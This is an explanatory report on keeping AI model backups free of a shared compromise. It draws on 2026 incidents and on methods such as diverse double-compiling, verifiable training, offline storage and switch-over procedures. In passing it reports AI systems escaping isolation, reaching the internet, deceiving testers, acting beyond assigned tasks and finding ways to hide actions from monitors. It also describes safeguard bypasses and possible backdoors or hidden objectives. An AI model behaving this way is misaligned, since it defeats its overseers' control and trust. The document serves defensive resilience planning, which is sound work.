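Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a government letter that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

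Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. IsDown's status log (2026) lists the suspension at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, so customers had almost no time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic still had the weights and could have run them, so another copy would not have helped.

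Customers who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through other companies also lost access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, removed both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all of Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day, according to a note on its launch announcement (GitHub, 2026).

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, though customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had to wait for those services to restore it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

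Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic says it blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Customers who had tested their software with Fable 5 in June would have had to test it again in July.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It reported that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, customers could have done that particular security work with a model from another lineage.

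If other models could do what had alarmed the government, applying the same standard to all developers might have led it to withdraw the backups too. Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially stop every frontier developer from releasing new models. The legal standard would then be a coupling factor, and separate weights, data and owners would not protect backups from it.

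### What customers switched to

Copilot users could switch to Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, which GitHub said were unaffected. The Next Web reports that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 for production had to go back to GPT-5.5 or earlier Opus models. It calls this a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. It is unclear how many developers chose each model.

Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models in the previous week on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Most of that use came before Anthropic shut down Fable 5 on the Friday evening of that week, so the figures are not evidence that the shutdown led users to move to Chinese suppliers.

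The record of errors on Opus 4.8 also doesn't show whether the fallback was overloaded. Investigators would need Anthropic's traffic figures to find out. IsDown's log shows elevated errors a little over an hour after the suspension notice, and more on 15 and 16 June. A rush of former Fable 5 users might have caused them, but the log gives no cause. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records an earlier 27-minute incident on 6 June, before Fable 5 came out.

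Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) points out that the damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Some firms could still have come to depend on it without choosing to, because, as The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns, some business software automatically adopts the newest model. Copilot's business customers had some protection from this. GitHub left Fable 5 off until an administrator enabled it, so customers who had not yet enabled it lost nothing when it was suspended.

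Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, recommends against relying on Anthropic's automatic switch to Opus or Sonnet models. It tells customers to choose a replacement for each kind of work, and to pause any work where lower quality, different safety behaviour or different tool use would be unacceptable. Gartner thinks people may have to take back work that depended on the most advanced abilities. This advice doesn't show that any company's staff actually did so.

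Mythos 5's users probably had the hardest time finding a replacement. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other. Its closest relative, Fable 5, could not serve as a fallback because the same order covered both. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more of its American and foreign partners, so some defenders went without the model for longer than the public went without Fable 5.

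Anthropic's two statements don't establish whether Opus 4.8 comes from the same lineage as Fable 5. This didn't matter in June, because the order applied to only two models. If the government had suspected a backdoor in the weights, customers would have needed to know this before trusting Opus 4.8.

A government can also act against a whole company. The US government blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Horší než zbraň hromadného ničení. Některé modely Anthropicu jsou omezeny* on the Czech technology site mobilenet.cz. If a blacklisting covers everything a supplier makes, customers can't fall back on one of that supplier's older models, even one from a different lineage.

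### OpenAI's pause and cancelled model

In September 2026, a research model that was supposed to be training without internet access exploited a configuration error, got online and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and running them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

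The pause mainly deprived OpenAI's own researchers of the models. Customers kept the models that OpenAI had already released and gained new ones during the pause. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* mentions that the company launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before 29 September (Gangwar, 2026).

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. During the pause in training, it used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some also moved between systems or communicated across the boundaries meant to isolate them. OpenAI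 fixed the weaknesses and now trains its frontier models without internet access.

The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker evidence if the agents that did the testing came from the same lineage as the models they were helping to contain. If that lineage had a hidden objective, the agents might not have reported the best routes. There is no sign that this happened, but a test by related models couldn't rule it out.

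METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

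OpenAI had also planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It cancelled the release after internal tests in which the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar's source for this account is The Wall Street Journal, not OpenAI. No customers lost access to GPT-6.1 Astra because it had never been released, and GPT-6 Astra remained the most capable OpenAI model available to them.

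OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and has since released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Webtekno places them all in the GPT-6 generation, which doesn't establish whether they share a base. If they do, and GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to deceive came from that base, cancelling its release left other models with the same base in service.

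OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "critical" for cybersecurity risk and "high" for biological and chemical risk, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A government order against models with those ratings would therefore remove both, even if they came from separate lineages. Sol otherwise looks like an attractive standby for Astra, since it scores within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost.

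### Shared gateways and software

Many users reach AI models through a gateway, a service that connects them to models from several companies. They can easily switch models when one becomes unavailable. On 12 June, Copilot users who lost access to Fable 5 only had to choose another model from a menu.

For 69 minutes on 17 June, most of GitHub Copilot's frontier models either disappeared from the model menu or returned an error, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). The cause was a configuration change that GitHub's production system treated as invalid, and engineers fixed the problem by reversing the change. Users could still choose one of the remaining models. Few people noticed because the failure came at a quiet time of day.

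A 69-minute gateway failure can cancel much of the benefit of a second supplier. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both would be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the customer reached both through one gateway, a single failure of this length would more than double the time without either model. A direct account with one of the suppliers would avoid this.

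In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, gateway software that links users to many AI providers. Such a gateway usually holds the customer's access keys for every provider and handles all requests and answers. An attacker who controlled one could do more damage than an accidental outage would, by stealing the keys, changing the answers or blocking the switch to a backup. The customer might then have to cancel every key, which would cut off the main model and the backup together, even if the two models had nothing in common.

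Separate services can also rely on the same underlying software. During its tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in several popular web programs, including Node.js and Envoy. An attacker could send malicious data that let them run their own code on the affected system. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone recognized it as a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time. Two AI companies that used Envoy to handle incoming requests could have been open to the same attack, whatever models they ran.

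### Replacements and hidden faults

The table compares all the cases except the LiteLLM attack and the blacklisting of Anthropic. "Unclear" means the companies' announcements and the news reports above don't show whether the models share a base.

| Case | What failed | How long | What took over | Same lineage? | Who lost capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | Software that ran the model | Less than a day | The same model, once fixed | Yes | Affected ChatGPT users |
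| GPT-4o, 2025 | An update to the model | About four days | The previous version | Yes | Hardly anyone |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Permission to offer it | 19 days | Other Claude models or GPT-5.5 | Unclear for Opus 4.8, no for GPT-5.5 | Users with work that needed Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5, 2026 | Permission to offer it | Two weeks or more | No equal replacement | Does not apply | Cyberdefenders, especially outside the US |
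| OpenAI's pause, 2026 | Isolation of a research model | 11 days | Released models stayed in service | Unclear | OpenAI's researchers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The model's behaviour in tests | Never released | GPT-6 Astra stayed in service | Unclear | No existing customers |
| Copilot, 2026 | Configuration of the gateway | 69 minutes | Models still on the menu | Depends on the user's choice | Users of the missing models |

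None of these cases is known to have involved a backdoor or hidden objective shared by a whole lineage. The closest is GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly tried to deceive its testers, but they noticed, and the report concerns only that model.

Backdoors could be more common than these cases suggest, because a list of publicized failures omits any backdoor that nobody has noticed. The list may also omit successful backups, since a company that switches models without interrupting its customers has little reason to announce it. Because the cases are few and were chosen because they became public, they can't be used to estimate how often lineages fail or backups work.

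The cases also provide little evidence about cold spares. When another model took over, it was either already in service or had been in service a few days earlier, so none of these operators had to bring a stored model back into use.

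## How to keep a backup free of the same compromise

No operator in those incidents had to take a model out of long storage and decide whether to trust it. An operator who relies on a stored backup must keep compromises out when choosing, checking, storing, refreshing, testing and switching to the model. There is no standard procedure for this with AI models. Most of the useful advice comes from older work on compilers and on ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.

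### Choosing what to keep separate

A fully independent backup would need separate data, code, hardware and people. Few operators could afford that, and even rival companies usually share several of these. The table lists the most likely shared dependencies, which are inferred from how companies build models, not taken from a survey.

| Dependency | Why two lineages often share it | How to separate it |
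|---|---|---|
| Web text | Developers collect many of the same public pages | Compare lists of sources, or use pages collected at different times |
| Model outputs | They are cheap training data, and they also spread across the web | Have people or a third lineage write and grade the examples |
| Training and server software | A few free packages dominate | Use different packages for the backup |
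| Processors and drivers | Few companies make suitable ones | Buy from a second maker |
| Cloud company and login service | One account is easier to manage | Use a separate company and separate logins |
| Staff and contractors | Specialists are scarce and expensive | Give the backup its own team |
| Safety tests | Developers use the same public tests, sometimes with the same model as judge | Have another group write private tests |

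Attackers have already exploited shared software. RAND (2024), a US research organization, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* that someone planted a malicious component in a prerelease version of PyTorch, a popular package for building models, and took sensitive data from infected machines. Two developers who had installed that version would both have been exposed, even if their training data were completely different.

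*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable governments. It calls for a range of suppliers "where feasible", but connections between secure sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

Two AI models can't fully protect each other, because only one of them does the work at a time. An operator with a limited budget should probably first choose a backup with a different base model that was not trained on the main model's outputs. Separate logins and administrators come next, since they cost little compared with training. A second make of processor is expensive and guards against a narrower set of failures, so the operator can add it later.

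### Hidden attacks in the tools

Even a team that writes all its own code depends on a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into instructions for a processor. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could carry an attack that nobody would find by reading its source code. It works like this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program of the Unix operating system, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
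2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who later rebuilds the compiler from the clean source will use the compromised version, which puts both changes back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An AI model that helps write the code or training data for its successor could pass on a hidden objective in a similar way, as in Forethought's scenario of secretly loyal systems.

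Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for Thompson's attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. The simplest case is a suspect compiler, A, that its developers say they built by having it compile its own source. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, T. The test then runs as follows:

1. Compile A's source with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the tester can repeat the build, though a compromised compiler can also pass.
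2. Compile A's source with T to produce a new compiler, B. Its instructions will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave like A.
3. Compile A's source again, this time with B, to produce C.
4. Compare C with A bit by bit.

If A contains no hidden attack, A and B behave alike, so they compile the same source into the same file, and C matches A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, C will lack the attack and differ from A. T can be slow, and it needs to handle only the features that A's source uses. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test.

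Wheeler tried the method on version 3.0.4 of GCC, a widely used compiler, with a compiler called icc as T. At first the files didn't match, although nobody had attacked GCC. The finished program contained the name of the folder where he had built it, and GCC's build procedure copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it. Once he corrected for such differences, the files were identical. A mismatch can therefore have a harmless cause, and finding the cause can take a long time.

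Two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain Thompson's attack by accident, because it requires elaborate code that recognizes particular programs and copies itself. Knight and Leveson's finding that programmers working separately make the same mistakes is therefore a weak objection to this test, since those mistakes were accidental.

A more serious limit is that the test shows only that a compiler matches its source. If the source contains malicious code, both A and C will contain it, so somebody still has to read the source. An attacker can also exploit gaps between checks by putting malicious code into the source of version 2 and removing it in version 3. If the developers used version 2 to compile version 3, the compiled program can still be compromised even though its source is clean. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every version before anyone compiles with it. An AI developer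 whose models help train their successors has the same reason to check every generation.

Operators can use Wheeler's method today on the compilers that build a backup's server software. It doesn't work directly on the model's weights.

### Repeating a training run

In principle, a second team could check the weights by treating the training data and code as the source and the weights as the finished program. It would repeat the training with different tools and see whether it got the same weights. But even without tampering, two training runs usually give different weights, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of processors working together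 may add numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow over weeks of training.

Repeating a training run also takes about as much computing as the original, or roughly $2.8 million worth for Olmo 3's larger Think model. Outsiders could attempt it only if the developer had released its data, code and settings, as the Olmo team did.

Even repeating the training run exactly would not show that the model was safe, because the same poisoned data would produce the same backdoor. A person can read a compiler's source code, but not all of the data used to pretrain a model like Olmo 3. That pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.4 trillion words, which would take one person more than 30,000 years to read without a break at 250 words a minute.

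Researchers have made some progress on the first two problems. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers keep a record of a training run, including its data and intermediate states, which an auditor can check by rerunning parts of it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) deals with rounding. Its method trains at higher precision than needed, rounds the intermediate results and records the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. The method reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, but only for models of up to 117 million weights, and Kimi K2.5 has almost 9,000 times as many.

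Rerunning only part of the training saves money but can miss a small change. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and an auditor repeats 50 chosen at random. If someone tampered with 60 segments, the auditor has about a 96% chance of repeating at least one of them, but the chance falls to 5% if someone tampered with only one. For Olmo 3's larger Think model, repeating 5% of the run would cost about $140,000.

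This kind of verification would be most useful against a developer that lied about its data, or an intruder who altered a training run in progress. It could also confirm that a backup's developer had not started from the main model's weights. It offers no protection if everyone involved used poisoned data without knowing it was poisoned.

### What audits can find

An audit of the training data can find known malicious pages, suspicious phrases that appear unusually often, and material that two developers have in common. It is much less likely to find a trigger made of ordinary words or a trait that passes between models through subliminal learning. Thiergart and colleagues call detecting such attacks an open research problem and say the best current defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Their standard still requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging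 area until automated tools and people have checked it, which at least leaves time for a warning to arrive before training begins.

Audits of the weights have similar limits. They can show that a file has changed, reveal some relationships between models and, in small experiments, identify simple traits such as a favourite animal. But no audit can yet show that a model has no backdoor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to test them all, and the real trigger might be longer or depend on the date.

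An audit that finds nothing should therefore make operators somewhat more confident in a backup, but it can't replace a separate origin. An audit that finds a problem is more informative, because it gives them a definite reason to reject or investigate the model.

### Offline and unalterable storage

Once operators have chosen and checked a backup, they need to store it where an intruder in the main system can't reach it. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends keeping backups offline and encrypted, because many kinds of ransomware look for connected backups and delete or encrypt them. In *Offline backups in an online world*, James L writes for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the agency has seen many cases of ransomware encrypting backups on connected USB and network drives along with the originals, and that ransomware has also compromised backups in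 cloud storage.

Operators sometimes have to connect a backup to update or test it. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC's rule is to connect backups only when necessary and never all at the same time. If two disks are kept in separate places and only one is connected, an intruder who destroys that one still can't reach the other. Operators can't unplug a cloud service this way, so a cloud backup depends on strict control over who can log in.

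Operators can also use storage that blocks changes to saved files. The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggest blocking every request to delete or alter a backup. This protects against ransomware and stolen administrator passwords, provided that the administrator can't switch the block off. It also preserves compromised versions, so operators need a separate record of which versions they no longer trust.

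The people who run a main system and its backup are another link between the two. The University of Pennsylvania advises its departments to define separately who can make backups and who can restore them. Thiergart and colleagues go further and require two people to authorize critical operations on protected models. For an AI backup, the main model's administrators should have no login for the backup's storage, and the two systems should not use the same login service. One reason for this caution is that OpenAI found weaknesses in the services it had left connected to its research systems.

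This advice was mostly written with ordinary data and human attackers in mind. A misaligned model may be harder to keep out, because it works inside the organization and people rely on it. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider threat and think many defences against governments would also work against it. But their first draft includes no measures specific to misaligned models.

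### Hashes and signatures

Operators also need to check that the weights they take out of storage are the ones they put in. They can do this with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, even for the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights. Changing one bit of the file changes the value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same value. Operators calculate the hash when they store the weights and keep it somewhere else. Before using the weights, they calculate the hash again and compare the two.

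If the hash is stored with the weights, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature makes this harder. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file, so it is only as trustworthy as the protection of that key. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused the keys that Microsoft uses to sign software. Keeping the signing key offline would reduce this risk.

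Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the weights were clean to begin with. If an attacker poisoned a model in January and its developer signed and stored it in March, both will still be correct in December. They protect a backup only against changes made after March.

Comparing hashes can show that two files are almost certainly the same model, but it can't show that two models are independent. Fine-tuning, quantizing or altering a single weight changes the hash, so files with different hashes may still contain closely related models.

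### The theft risk of extra copies

Each extra copy of a secret model gives thieves another target. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding an additional copy that is less secure than the main one. RAND cites the case of Uber, where attackers obtained backups of databases with user data from a less protected environment. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists extra copies among the main routes for an attack. RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, and says that many other protections depend on this.

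The added risk depends on how the operators store the copies. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the main model, and operators add three copies with the same protection. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves steal at least one of the four in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Now suppose the three copies are encrypted, and thieves have a 1% chance of getting each disk and a separate 1% chance of getting its key. The chance of a usable theft then rises only from 1% to about 1.03%. This depends on keeping the disks and keys apart, since one bribed employee with access to both would remove most of the benefit.

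An encrypted backup is useless if its operators lose the key. They can split the key among three people so that any two can reconstruct it. If one person loses their share, the other two can still decrypt the backup, and no one can decrypt it alone.

A backup on a disk in a vault may also be safer than the model it copies. RAND points out that commercial models usually have to be online, which limits how far their owners can isolate them, whereas a cold backup needs no connection. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive weights inside enclaves, which are isolated parts of a secure network with a physical limit on how much data can leave. If that limit were one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than four years to send out Kimi K3's weights. Under their proposal, each enclave has to be in a single building and transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted disks,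 but a developer could still keep a backup in a second enclave.

RAND advises limiting copies, but its study covers only theft, not keeping a model available and unaltered, so it doesn't settle how many backups a developer should keep. Thiergart and colleagues include all three aims but don't say how to balance them. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, it may not be sensible to keep more than one well-guarded backup. A developer of a less dangerous model has more reason to worry about losing it.

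The theft objection doesn't apply to a backup with open weights, since anyone can already download them. But attackers can also study the backup at leisure and prepare prompts that defeat it. An operator can make this a little harder by not revealing which open model it uses.

### Choosing a restore point

Operators who keep earlier versions of a model have to decide how many to keep and how far back to go after a compromise. If they store a snapshot every three months and discover a backdoor that an attacker added eight months ago, they need a snapshot more than eight months old to restore a version without that backdoor.

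The newest clean snapshot will be between 8 and 11 months old, depending on when the compromise is discovered. If the newest snapshot is one month old at that point, the others are four, seven and ten months old, and only the last is clean. If the newest is two and a half months old, the third newest, at eight and a half months, is clean. At the recent rate of progress, a snapshot 8 to 11 months old is 10 to 13 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

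Four snapshots are always enough here, because the fourth is at least nine months old. Three are enough only if the newest is at least two months old when operators discover the backdoor, which would happen about a third of the time if discovery were equally likely on any day. In general, if D is the dwell time and s is the time between snapshots, operators need to keep D/s snapshots, rounded up to a whole number, plus one.

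| Time between snapshots | Newest clean one, dwell time of 8 months | Snapshots needed | Newest clean one, dwell time of 2 years | Snapshots needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8–20 months old | 2 | 24–36 months old | 3 |
| Three months | 8–11 months old | 4 | 24–27 months old | 9 |
| One month | 8–9 months old | 9 | 24–25 months old | 25 |

However often operators take snapshots, the newest clean one will be at least as old as the dwell time, the period between the compromise and its discovery. Only finding the compromise sooner can lower that minimum age. Operators can't know the dwell time in advance, and RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats (well-resourced intruders) stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Disks are cheap enough to keep snapshots for several years, though each snapshot of a secret model adds some risk of theft.

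The calculation depends on investigators dating the compromise correctly. They may find a strange login from eight months ago and miss an earlier one. The choice of backup also depends on what the attacker changed. If the attacker altered the weights directly, a snapshot from the week before is clean. But if the attacker planted a backdoor through documents that developers collected two years before training, every snapshot of the finished model will contain it, and operators will need a model of another lineage.

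Refreshing the backup brings it into contact with the main system, so it makes sense to delay trusting each new version. Operators could quarantine each snapshot for three months, keep the previous backup ready in the meantime, and discard the new snapshot if someone found a problem. The delay would lower the backup's capability by about 3.6 points on average, and it would help only with problems found within those three months.

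### Drills

CISA advises testing backups regularly in a disaster-recovery scenario. Checking the hash is only a small part of this for an AI model, because a stored model also needs its tokenizer, server software, drivers, prompts and tools, and any of these can stop working with newer equipment. CISA and RAND both recommend keeping "golden images", clean, ready-made copies of a system's software and settings. Without one, operators might be unable to run the model even if its weights are intact.

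In a full drill, staff who don't normally run the main model would copy the backup from storage, start the copy on clean machines and give it a sample of real work. They would record how long this took and which tasks failed. They should use only the copy and erase it afterwards, so that a problem on the test machines can't reach the stored original.

More frequent drills find faults sooner. If a cold backup has a 10% chance each year of becoming unusable without anyone noticing, a yearly drill leaves an average chance of about 5% that it will fail when operators need it. A drill every three months reduces this to a little over 1%. Each drill also takes the backup out of its vault and exposes it to people and machines, so the small further gain from monthly drills may not be worth the added exposure.

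A drill can't show whether the backup has a backdoor, but operators could use it to compare the backup's answers with those from earlier drills. If the hash and software are the same but the answers have changed noticeably, something in the equipment or settings needs attention.

### Who can order the switch

Someone must have clear authority to stop the main model, including at night and during holidays. If only one person has it, that person may be unreachable, mistaken or corrupt. If any one of five people can use it, someone is more likely to be reachable, but the risk of error or misuse rises. If each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one could misuse the authority is 4.9%. Requiring any two of the five to agree cuts that to about 0.1%, if their conduct is independent. If each can be reached 90% of the time, fewer than two would be available on only about one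 occasion in 2,000.

A two-person rule may still be too slow for an attack in progress. Operators could let one person pause the main model briefly but require two to start the backup. They should also agree in advance on the conditions for a switch, because people under pressure may hesitate to stop a profitable service, and a capable model might give them plausible reasons to wait. The people deciding whether to switch need evidence that the model can't edit. For its second-highest level of security, RAND recommends protecting monitoring logs with hardware, which would make it harder for an intruder or the model to change them.

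Emergency access can itself be a weakness. RAND's interviewees described "break glass" access, which lets a few people bypass normal controls in an emergency, for instance to reach every encryption key. RAND is especially concerned about it because it bypasses so many defences. A backup needs some form of emergency access, but the credentials for it should open only the backup, and every use should alert several people.

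### Keeping the main model's influence out

After a serious compromise, the order of the steps matters, because connecting the backup too early could expose it to the same intruder. A cautious sequence would be:

1. Stop the main model and cancel its credentials, including the provider keys held by any gateway such as LiteLLM.
2. Copy the backup onto clean machines and leave at least one other copy offline.
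3. Check the hash and signature with software that did not come from the compromised system.
4. Test the backup on prepared tasks.
5. Connect it to the most urgent services first, and add others as staff confirm that it is working properly.

The main model should have no part in choosing the backup, writing the tests, running the switch or judging whether the replacement is good enough. This will be inconvenient for organizations that already use the model for much of their programming. They could give this work to a model of another lineage, or keep the switch simple enough for people to write and check it themselves.

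The main model can also influence its backup through unfinished work. An AI agent may leave behind notes, plans, stored memories and half-written code, which the backup would normally read to continue the work. If the main model was compromised, any of these could contain false information or instructions that mislead the backup, even if the backup was trained completely separately.

Operators can reduce this danger by restarting tasks from records that the main model didn't write, such as customers' original requests or readings from equipment. If they have to use its notes, people or simple software can extract only the necessary facts. Code that the model wrote before the switch is harder to deal with, because it may be running throughout the organization and replacing the model doesn't remove it. Staff would have to review the most sensitive parts, starting with anything that controls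 logins, payments or access to the remaining offline copy.
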